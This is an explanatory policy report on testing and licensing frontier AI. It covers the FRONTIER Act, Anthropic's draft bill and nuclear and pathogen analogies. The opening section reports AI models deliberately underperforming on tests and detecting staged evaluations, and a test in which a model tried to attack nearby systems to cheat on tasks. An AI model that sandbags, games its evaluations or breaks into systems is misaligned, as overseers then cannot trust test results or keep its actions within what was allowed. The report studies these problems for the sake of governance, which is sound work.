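Unlike a drone being weighed, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who suspect sandbagging should either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

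The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result may reflect better training, but it would be weaker evidence of that if Astra could tell that the opportunity was staged. Its break-ins at Zero Energy do not raise this doubt, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

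A regulator could reasonably impose duties because of a high score. Exempting a model because of a low score would be riskier, unless the developer showed that the testers had used good tools, made enough attempts and checked for sandbagging.

### Companies that judge their own models

Developers run most of these tests, interpret them and bear the consequences of the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other senior official make the final decision on a risk assessment, although the board and an independent trust also see it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

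Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outsiders need access. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that it seemed plausible that the company did exceed that figure, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

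METR's work also shows the limits of outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps, but readers cannot check its reasoning. An official evaluator with legal access and a duty of secrecy would face a similar limit, as the secret studies of HALEU have shown, but it would not depend on the company's consent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release.

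### Results that come late

By the time testers find a dangerous ability, the model already exists, so a spy could steal it and the company's own staff may be using it. Testing can also cause harm. An evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers can test unfinished versions during training. OpenAI did this with Astra and made its announcement on 7 August, almost four weeks before release. Once a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes to develop these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based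 arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

A company can also withdraw a model that it offers as an online service. The critique of OpenAI's framework argues that small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before anything larger happened, which would give the developer time to act. This is a reasonable defence of late testing for hosted models, but it fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. It also does not address damage that a model causes inside the company before release.

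## Proposals to license advanced AI

A licence would address the problem of late test results by requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Neither American nor EU law requires such a licence for general-purpose AI. Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, but the main federal proposals of 2026 rely on audits and emergency powers to stop a model.

### The calls of 2023

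In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman gave no figure for the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that developers below the threshold, including open-source projects, should not be subject to licences or audits.

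Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The second criterion depends on a model's intended use, so it could cover systems too small to meet a threshold based on scale. Two years later the senators introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model.

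Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), its most important requirements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would put a condition on government purchases. The institute objects that the blueprint presents these obligations as a list, although they must be carried out in sequence and depend on steps it omits.

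### Licences for hardware, training and release

Calls for licensing in 2023 did not specify which activities would need a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the work into three stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A government could also issue a single licence at the start, or license only the release and check then how the developer had trained the model. Smith warned against ignoring the earlier stages, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone applied to release it.

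His licence conditions would cover security, regular testing during training, and monitoring after release. He suggested the Commerce Department as the licensing body because of its experience with export controls, or the Energy Department because of its laboratories and its authority over nuclear secrets. Others wanted a new agency. Smith thought the regulator's most important quality might be the ability to act quickly.

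A 2024 action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the State Department, combines licences with a ban. A new agency would set tiers of training compute. Developers would need permission to train and deploy models above one tier, and training above a higher tier would be illegal. In the plan's example, the ban would begin just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. xAI's Grok 4 later used more than twenty times as much compute as GPT-4, so a fixed limit at that level would have prohibited it.

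ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, also published its plan in 2024. Under the plan, a national regulator would issue separate licences for large data centres, for training runs above a compute limit, and for new applications that extend a licensed model's abilities. Some work, including any attempt to build superintelligence, would be illegal regardless of the developer's precautions.

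| Proposal | What needs a licence | Trigger | Licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI projects | Scale of capability | New agency |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developers | Sophisticated general-purpose model, or high-risk use | Independent oversight body |
| Smith | Data centres, training and release | Frontier models, with no fixed number | Commerce, Energy or a new agency |
| Gladstone AI | Training and release | Training compute | New agency |
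| ControlAI | Data centres, training and new applications | Mainly computing power | National regulator |

### Approval modelled on drug regulation

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who testified to Congress, recommended a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would involve and defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. President Biden's AI order met only half of this definition, since developers had to report test results but the government could not refuse permission.

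A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people in several phases. It submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug and can later withdraw it. The FDA's power to refuse improves the testing, because the agency usually demands more evidence than a company would gather for itself, and a company with other drugs in development wants to keep the agency's trust. Most of the cost comes from the trials before the decision.

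Carpenter and Ezell argue that the system depends on conditions that AI often does not meet:

- **A definable product.** A molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
- **Measurable risks.** Drug testers know to look for liver damage, and many side effects are common enough to count. Nobody has enough data to assign reliable probabilities to an AI catastrophe.
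- **Visible activity.** Drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists. A company can train a model in a private data centre.
- **An identifiable firm.** One company may train a model, another modify it and a third sell it to the public.

They do not rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules and from better testing methods, and they take no position on whether the FDA's system is the best for drugs. They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, as is the case for the most advanced AI.

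### What nuclear and select agent law could reach

The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's order was in force, considers whether the government could license AI without a new statute. It concludes that the government could not, but that some existing laws could cover part of the task.

The Atomic Energy Act controls uranium, but it also restricts the disclosure of data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. People already need permits to access this data, and an advanced model might be able to work out some of it from public sources. The Energy Department could therefore write safety criteria for models and declare that any model that fails them is likely to produce restricted data. The developer of such a model would then need a permit.

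The Institute for Law and AI considers this "somewhat unlikely". Developers could challenge the permits as a restriction on speech. The government might also struggle to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Even if courts upheld the plan, it would be a poor basis for general licensing, because a model that contained no information about nuclear weapons could still be dangerous in other ways.

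The select agent law is a weaker basis. It requires the health department to set security measures that keep terrorists and other criminals from getting listed pathogens and toxins. On an extremely broad reading, those measures could include controls on AI models that help people make these agents. But the department interprets its authority much more narrowly, and the institute expects that courts would reject a licensing scheme based on this law alone. Courts rejected a similarly broad reading when ATF interpreted the definition of a machine gun to cover bump stocks. The institute also doubts that the health department could regulate general-purpose models, though it might manage a scheme for models that design drugs or edit genes.

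A separate law makes it a crime to knowingly help someone develop a biological weapon, and lets the government ask a court to block such help before it happens. Nobody has used the law against the maker of a dual-use technology, and it is unclear whether releasing a model would count as "knowingly" helping.

Export controls are more promising because they already work through licences. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and exported the new versions until the department restricted those too, a year later. But export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they do little about published models. The government could also put safety conditions in its contracts, though a company could avoid them by giving up federal business.

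### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July and no action since. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

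The bill's duties build up in three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
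| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The bill would license only the verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to find that each one was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

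The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need permission to train or release a model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve help with weapons, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

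Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials must review the compute threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but they may only raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. The emergency power covers only models above the threshold, so the Secretary could not use it against a more efficient model below 10²⁶ operations, even if that model proved dangerous.

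States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic AI risks. This would displace much of California's and New York's frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes this as preventing a patchwork of state regulations. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers.

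### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Its thresholds for harm are close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

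Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would not defer to the judgement of the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

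Requiring a court order protects a developer from an administration that wants to punish it, and Hashim thinks Anthropic had its own conflicts with the government in mind. But a dangerous model could stay in use under Anthropic's draft while the court decided, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a company could lose weeks of business if the Secretary issued a mistaken order.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies", but after the criticism its head of federal affairs said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

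### The White House Accord

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of each model, a separate internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

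Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to Mascellino, the six also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

None of the three measures would license AI developers or their models:

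| Measure | Registration | Audits | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers | Yearly for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators | Periodic, by self-certified evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| White House Accord | None | By outside auditors, as a voluntary commitment | Only the company |

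### Entry barriers and regulatory capture

Many critics of licensing fear it would protect the companies that already lead the field. An established developer can more easily pay for lawyers and test reports, and withstand a delay of several months, than a new one can. Even Smith, who favours licensing, warned that complex or overly broad rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". For this reason, some critics were suspicious when Altman called for licensing in 2023.

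A high threshold removes much of the objection, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit, and a start-up below the threshold would need no permission. The objection is stronger against proposals that also license data centres or smaller training runs. But a high threshold exempts any dangerous model that a small company can build cheaply, so lawmakers cannot fully protect both new competitors and the public.

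A related fear is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI regulators are at risk because most of the experts work for developers or may want to. Private verifiers could face similar pressure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that under Anthropic's draft they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

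The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the GAO to report every year on verifiers' independence. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict because they could lose their licences. However, only very large developers would have to hire them, so a verifier might depend on one or two clients for most of its income.

### Open-weight models and foreign competition

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and modify the models. Critics argue that licensing would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because no developer can guarantee how others will use or change its model. Under such a ban, researchers and small companies that rely on free models would lose access to the most advanced ones.

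The case for deciding before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a regulator could not recall the copies afterward. Rather than ban publication altogether, the regulator could have the developer remove the model's safeguards, as a malicious user might, and test what the altered version could do. The FRONTIER Act is milder. It lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, but the developer would not have to wait for approval.

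An American licence would not bind developers abroad, and Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download. Altman objected in 2025 that if licensing slowed only American companies, the public could face much the same danger from foreign models, and the United States could lose its lead.

Supporters reply that licensing can also protect that lead. Smith would make developers guard their models against theft by foreign states, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that controls on release would keep companies from handing valuable technology to rivals. This is a good argument for security requirements during training, but such requirements do not help against a foreign developer that reaches the same capability by itself. Addressing that would take export controls or an international agreement.

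### Vague standards

Licensing requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the verifier simply multiplies the probability by the damage, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. At 6 per cent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails, but no current test can reliably distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one.

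The bill would reduce this uncertainty by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements and approve each verifier's methods. A precise rule is also less necessary than it was for drones, because only a few companies would face the question and they can afford expert advice. But a regulator with a vague standard could favour some companies over others, which makes the right to a hearing and court review more important.

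### Free speech and other grounds for litigation

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal court agreed that the rules restrained his speech, but the case ended without setting a binding precedent.

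Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build AI models but not their weights. People can read and discuss an algorithm, whereas weights only tell a computer what to do. The Institute for Law and AI thinks the case for restricting weights may be stronger than the case for restricting other software. Mark and Scher expect the Constitution to protect text that people produce with AI, but they think courts would probably uphold a licence for releasing models if developers had enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court required such safeguards in 1965, when it ruled that a film licensing board had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review.

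Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court than licensing, because the government would have to show that publishing a finding posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher still support both. They are confident that licensing would survive in court, but no court has ruled on a comparable scheme for AI. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

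Some consider slow procedure the largest legal obstacle to licensing. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not create the scheme by itself. Once Congress had acted, the agency would normally have to publish draft rules and consider public comments before enforcing final rules. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first rules, while the replacement policy on DNA screening came out 15 months after its deadline.

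Mark and Scher see little risk from claims that licensing would deprive developers of their rights without due process. They still advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a company that has spent heavily on training cannot claim it was promised a release.

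## Which lessons carry over from the older regimes to AI

Several proposals for controlling AI are modeled on older regimes. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA and that Altman suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Borrowing from older regimes makes sense only if AI shares the properties that made their thresholds workable.

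### Research on the nuclear analogy

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology far more often than with pathogens or guns. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. She selected 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas:

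- Early development of a powerful technology. These authors mostly draw warnings, especially from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body.
- International security. Some adapt theories of deterrence, and others suggest controlling advanced chips as governments control fissile material.
- International institutions. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium.
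- Domestic safety regulation. This newer and fairly optimistic group looks to bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some authors want developers to show that their risks stay below preset thresholds.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even where the two differ. Nuclear history provides terms for describing competition between states, examples of plans that failed, and precedents that make radical proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

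Copying a threshold requires a closer similarity than this, because the rule has to work on the new technology. Hatz also included only works that make recommendations for AI and engage with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. She adds that, as some of the authors acknowledge, there has been only one nuclear history, and nobody can know how it would have gone under different rules.

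Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. The main similarity they see is that both need finite physical inputs, such as centrifuges or reprocessing plants for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. But they find no equivalent in AI of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI models are also easy to copy, and the industry is mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

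Klyman and Piliero suggest a sharper line between civilian and military uses than exists. They say enrichment to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, yet American research reactors ran on such fuel for decades, and the HALEU dispute is about where to draw the line. Their argument about copying and private ownership is stronger. They conclude that governments can restrict behaviour even where they cannot contain a technology. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty to announce large AI training runs. They also want developers to assess risks before release, as scientists do for dangerous biological research.

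### Pathogens and firearms as precedents

Few authors have studied the select agent rules as a model for AI. The fullest attempt is *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It treats the program as a good precedent for licensing because the program covers research as well as finished products. From 2003 to 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, officials suspended or revoked ten registrations. This shows that officials used their power, but not how much risk they removed. Three former CDC officials told the researchers that registration worked well, though former staff may judge a program kindly. One of the officials also knew a scientist who faced a year's wait to register.

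Anderson-Samways and Acharya are more critical of the list itself, which covers known agents but few that someone might engineer. They prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires laboratories to assess the risks of research on other pathogens, including new ones, before getting a licence. The most strictly controlled agents account for only 0.2 per cent of the laboratory work that Canada regulates.

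*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also cites the select agent program, along with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products containing nuclear material. It proposes that developers register advanced models before release and that businesses check that the models they use are registered. The proposed registry would have no licensing requirement, so it would lack the power of refusal that Anderson-Samways and Acharya admire.

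No scholarly study appears to apply firearms licensing law to AI models. The Institute for Law and AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, includes nuclear weapons but not guns or pathogens. Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2022) discusses AI under the Second Amendment, but that concerns the right to bear arms, not licensing. Otherwise the comparison appears mainly in opinion pieces. Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* argues that wide access to AI, like wide gun ownership, protects people from those who would misuse it. The Daily Beast's *Why the Government Should Regulate AI Like We Do Drugs and Guns* uses the comparison to argue for regulation. Both conclusions depend on the writer's existing views on gun control.

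### Six properties compared

| Property | Uranium | Pathogens | Firearms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger follows a stable physical quantity | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Copying is free | No | Cheap, with a laboratory | For design files | Yes, for weights |
| Authorities can count and locate it | Mostly | Sites and people, but not every sample | Partly, by serial number | Chips, but not weights |
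| Control can come before creation | Yes | For laboratory-made agents | For licensed makers | Yes, for large training runs |
| Speed at which the proxy drifts | Very slow | Slow | Slow, until makers redesign | Fast |
| Experts agree on the harm | Largely | For the worst agents | Not on which features matter | On few points |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges and a data centre as the enrichment plant. The comparison fits the training process better than the resulting model. Uranium at 20 per cent enrichment is as dangerous now as it was in 1954, while 10²⁵ operations produce a much more capable model than they did in 2023. In this respect AI is more like pathogens, because no single measurement shows how dangerous either is. Anderson-Samways and Acharya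 compare the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities to that of predicting an organism's danger from its genes. But officials scoring a pathogen can usually consult records of past infections, whereas a new model has no such history, and its abilities change when someone gives it better tools.

Pathogens are also the closest match to AI models in how easily they can be copied, since a laboratory can grow more from a single vial. That still takes equipment and skill, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights exactly. Information about nuclear weapon design is easy to copy too, but Sastry and colleagues point out that having this information is often not enough to build a bomb. Published weights, by contrast, let a moderately skilled person skip training, the stage that needs the most computing.

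Files for 3D-printed guns are a closer parallel to downloadable AI models. According to *Ghost Guns*, the State Department told the company Defense Distributed that its blueprints counted as technical data under export controls. Such files now spread rapidly online. About two dozen police departments recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to Everytown figures in AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons*. These are still a small fraction of the guns police seize. Someone with a gun file must also print and assemble the parts, while a downloaded model needs only chips to run on.

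Inventory checks carry over better to chips than to model weights. Inspectors could track chips by serial number from factory to data centre, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive, but Sastry and colleagues see an advantage in the small number of suppliers. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Weights, like pathogens, can be copied, so a complete inventory does not prove that nobody has taken any. The select agent program deals with this by vetting people and premises, which could also work for AI until a developer publishes the weights.

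The select agent rules also offer a precedent for controlling a dangerous capability before anyone creates it. Between January 2014 and December 2021, officials received 113 requests about experiments that might need special approval, according to figures that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. Twenty needed it, and officials refused eight of those because the results could have made disease harder to control. A regulator could review AI training runs in the same way, but would have less information about the likely result, because AI developers know the compute and the data but not every ability that training will produce, whereas biologists can usually name the trait that an experiment is meant to produce.

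None of the three older regimes has had a proxy that goes out of date as fast as training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest. The closest precedent is the computer export limits of the 1990s. Officials raised those limits, but an AI threshold that tracked a fixed danger would have to fall, and each reduction would cover more developers.

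The drift is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. A fixed formula for lowering the threshold would not have accounted for that change.

Of the older regimes, the nuclear one differs most from AI in how far experts agree on the danger, because the effects of nuclear weapons were plain after Hiroshima. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, finds little consensus on which harms AI rules should address or how. Biology is a partial exception. In April 2026 a meeting of the International Dialogue on AI Safety asked states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).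 Even if states agree on the threat, they must still decide which models to control. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended concentrating on models built or adapted for biological work, rather than on all general-purpose models. Firearms law has a similar dispute, since everyone accepts that guns kill but people disagree about which features matter. Firearms researchers can count shootings, but AI researchers have no past catastrophe to learn from.

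### Three readings of the history

The older regimes support at least three conclusions: imprecise thresholds can still work, thresholds work only where a physical input is scarce, and they tend to stay in place after the reasons for them no longer apply.

The 20 per cent limit on enrichment is the best evidence that imprecise thresholds can be useful. Hafstad's figure was a compromise, yet it later gave governments a common target for removing more dangerous fuel. Sastry and colleagues call the nuclear regime a "proof of concept" for governing a dual-use technology worldwide, though they acknowledge it failed to stop North Korea. But the physics behind the enrichment limit stayed the same, whereas the error in a compute threshold grows every year even if nobody tries to exploit it. An imprecise AI threshold is therefore tolerable only if officials can correct the error faster than it grows.

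People who think control depends on scarcity can cite the difference between uranium and digital gun files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes export controls as reasonably effective for physical, traceable goods and less so for digital files. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *AI biorisk: a dose of reality* questions whether AI models are the right place to control biological risk, since the specialised equipment an attacker would need is easier to regulate.

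The select agent program is the main counterexample, because many listed agents occur in nature and the program still stops some risky work. Inconvenience alone can also deter people. New York legislators have proposed technology that would stop 3D printers from making guns. According to the Syracuse Law Review's article on "blueprint blocking", gun-rights groups expect determined makers to get around it, while supporters think it would discourage most others. Deterring most people helps against street crime, but it helps less against a catastrophe that one person could cause.

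Advanced chips are, for now, a scarce input to AI. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such control may influence when a capability spreads, but not whether it does. On this view, a compute threshold delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, and its value depends on what governments do in the meantime.

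A threshold can stay in law after the reason for it is gone. The clearest example is the barrel limit for rifles, which is still in the statute more than ninety years after Congress exempted handguns. Pathogen rules have also changed slowly. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite research that found American biosecurity policy slower to change than any other life-sciences regulation, with major reforms coming only after attacks or scares.

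An old threshold may become useful again, as the 20 per cent limit on uranium exports did after India's nuclear test. A threshold can also end too early, as the one in President Biden's order did, before anyone could learn whether it worked. Regular reviews could protect against both problems if reviewers could both raise and lower thresholds, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

### One model under three methods

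Suppose a firm with thirty employees downloads an open-weight model that a larger developer trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm trains it further on security research, using 2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.5 per cent of the original amount. The new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The firm wants to sell it to companies that test their own defences, and later to publish the weights.

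The list method would cover any model that officials had already judged dangerous and listed, but they have not assessed the firm's new model. If they had listed the original, a clause on derivatives like the one in the smallpox law could cover the new version, though someone would have to decide how much retraining creates a different model. Otherwise, officials might learn of the model only at its release, and even an emergency listing could come too late to stop the first downloads. Canada's approach would work better here because it would require the firm to assess its project's risks before starting.

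Under the quantity method, the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover the original developer but probably not the firm, which would need to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations of its own to count as the provider of a new model. California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cover neither company, even if the state added their operations together. The firm's small share is typical, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. A limit of 10²³ on any training, including fine-tuning, would cover the firm but also a great many harmless projects.

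A law using the feature method could describe the dangerous ability itself, much as the machine gun definition describes what a gun does. This would cover the firm's model however little it cost, but only if someone tested it well before release. If the firm sold the model without the software that lets it operate other programs, testing might not reveal the ability. The law could address this by borrowing the phrase "readily be converted" from gun law, which would let testers add any tools that a buyer could easily attach. The law could instead list design features, such as training on attack code. Such features are easier to check, but the list would also cover purely defensive products, and a developer could avoid the law by dropping a feature, as rifle makers did.

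Rules on the original model's release could also prevent the harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes linking preset risk thresholds to measures such as limits on releasing weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. To gather that evidence, the larger developer could have tried the firm's experiment itself. The computing would have cost about $140,000, at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations. But the developer would have had to guess that security research was the subject to test, and testing another subject on the same scale would cost about another $140,000.
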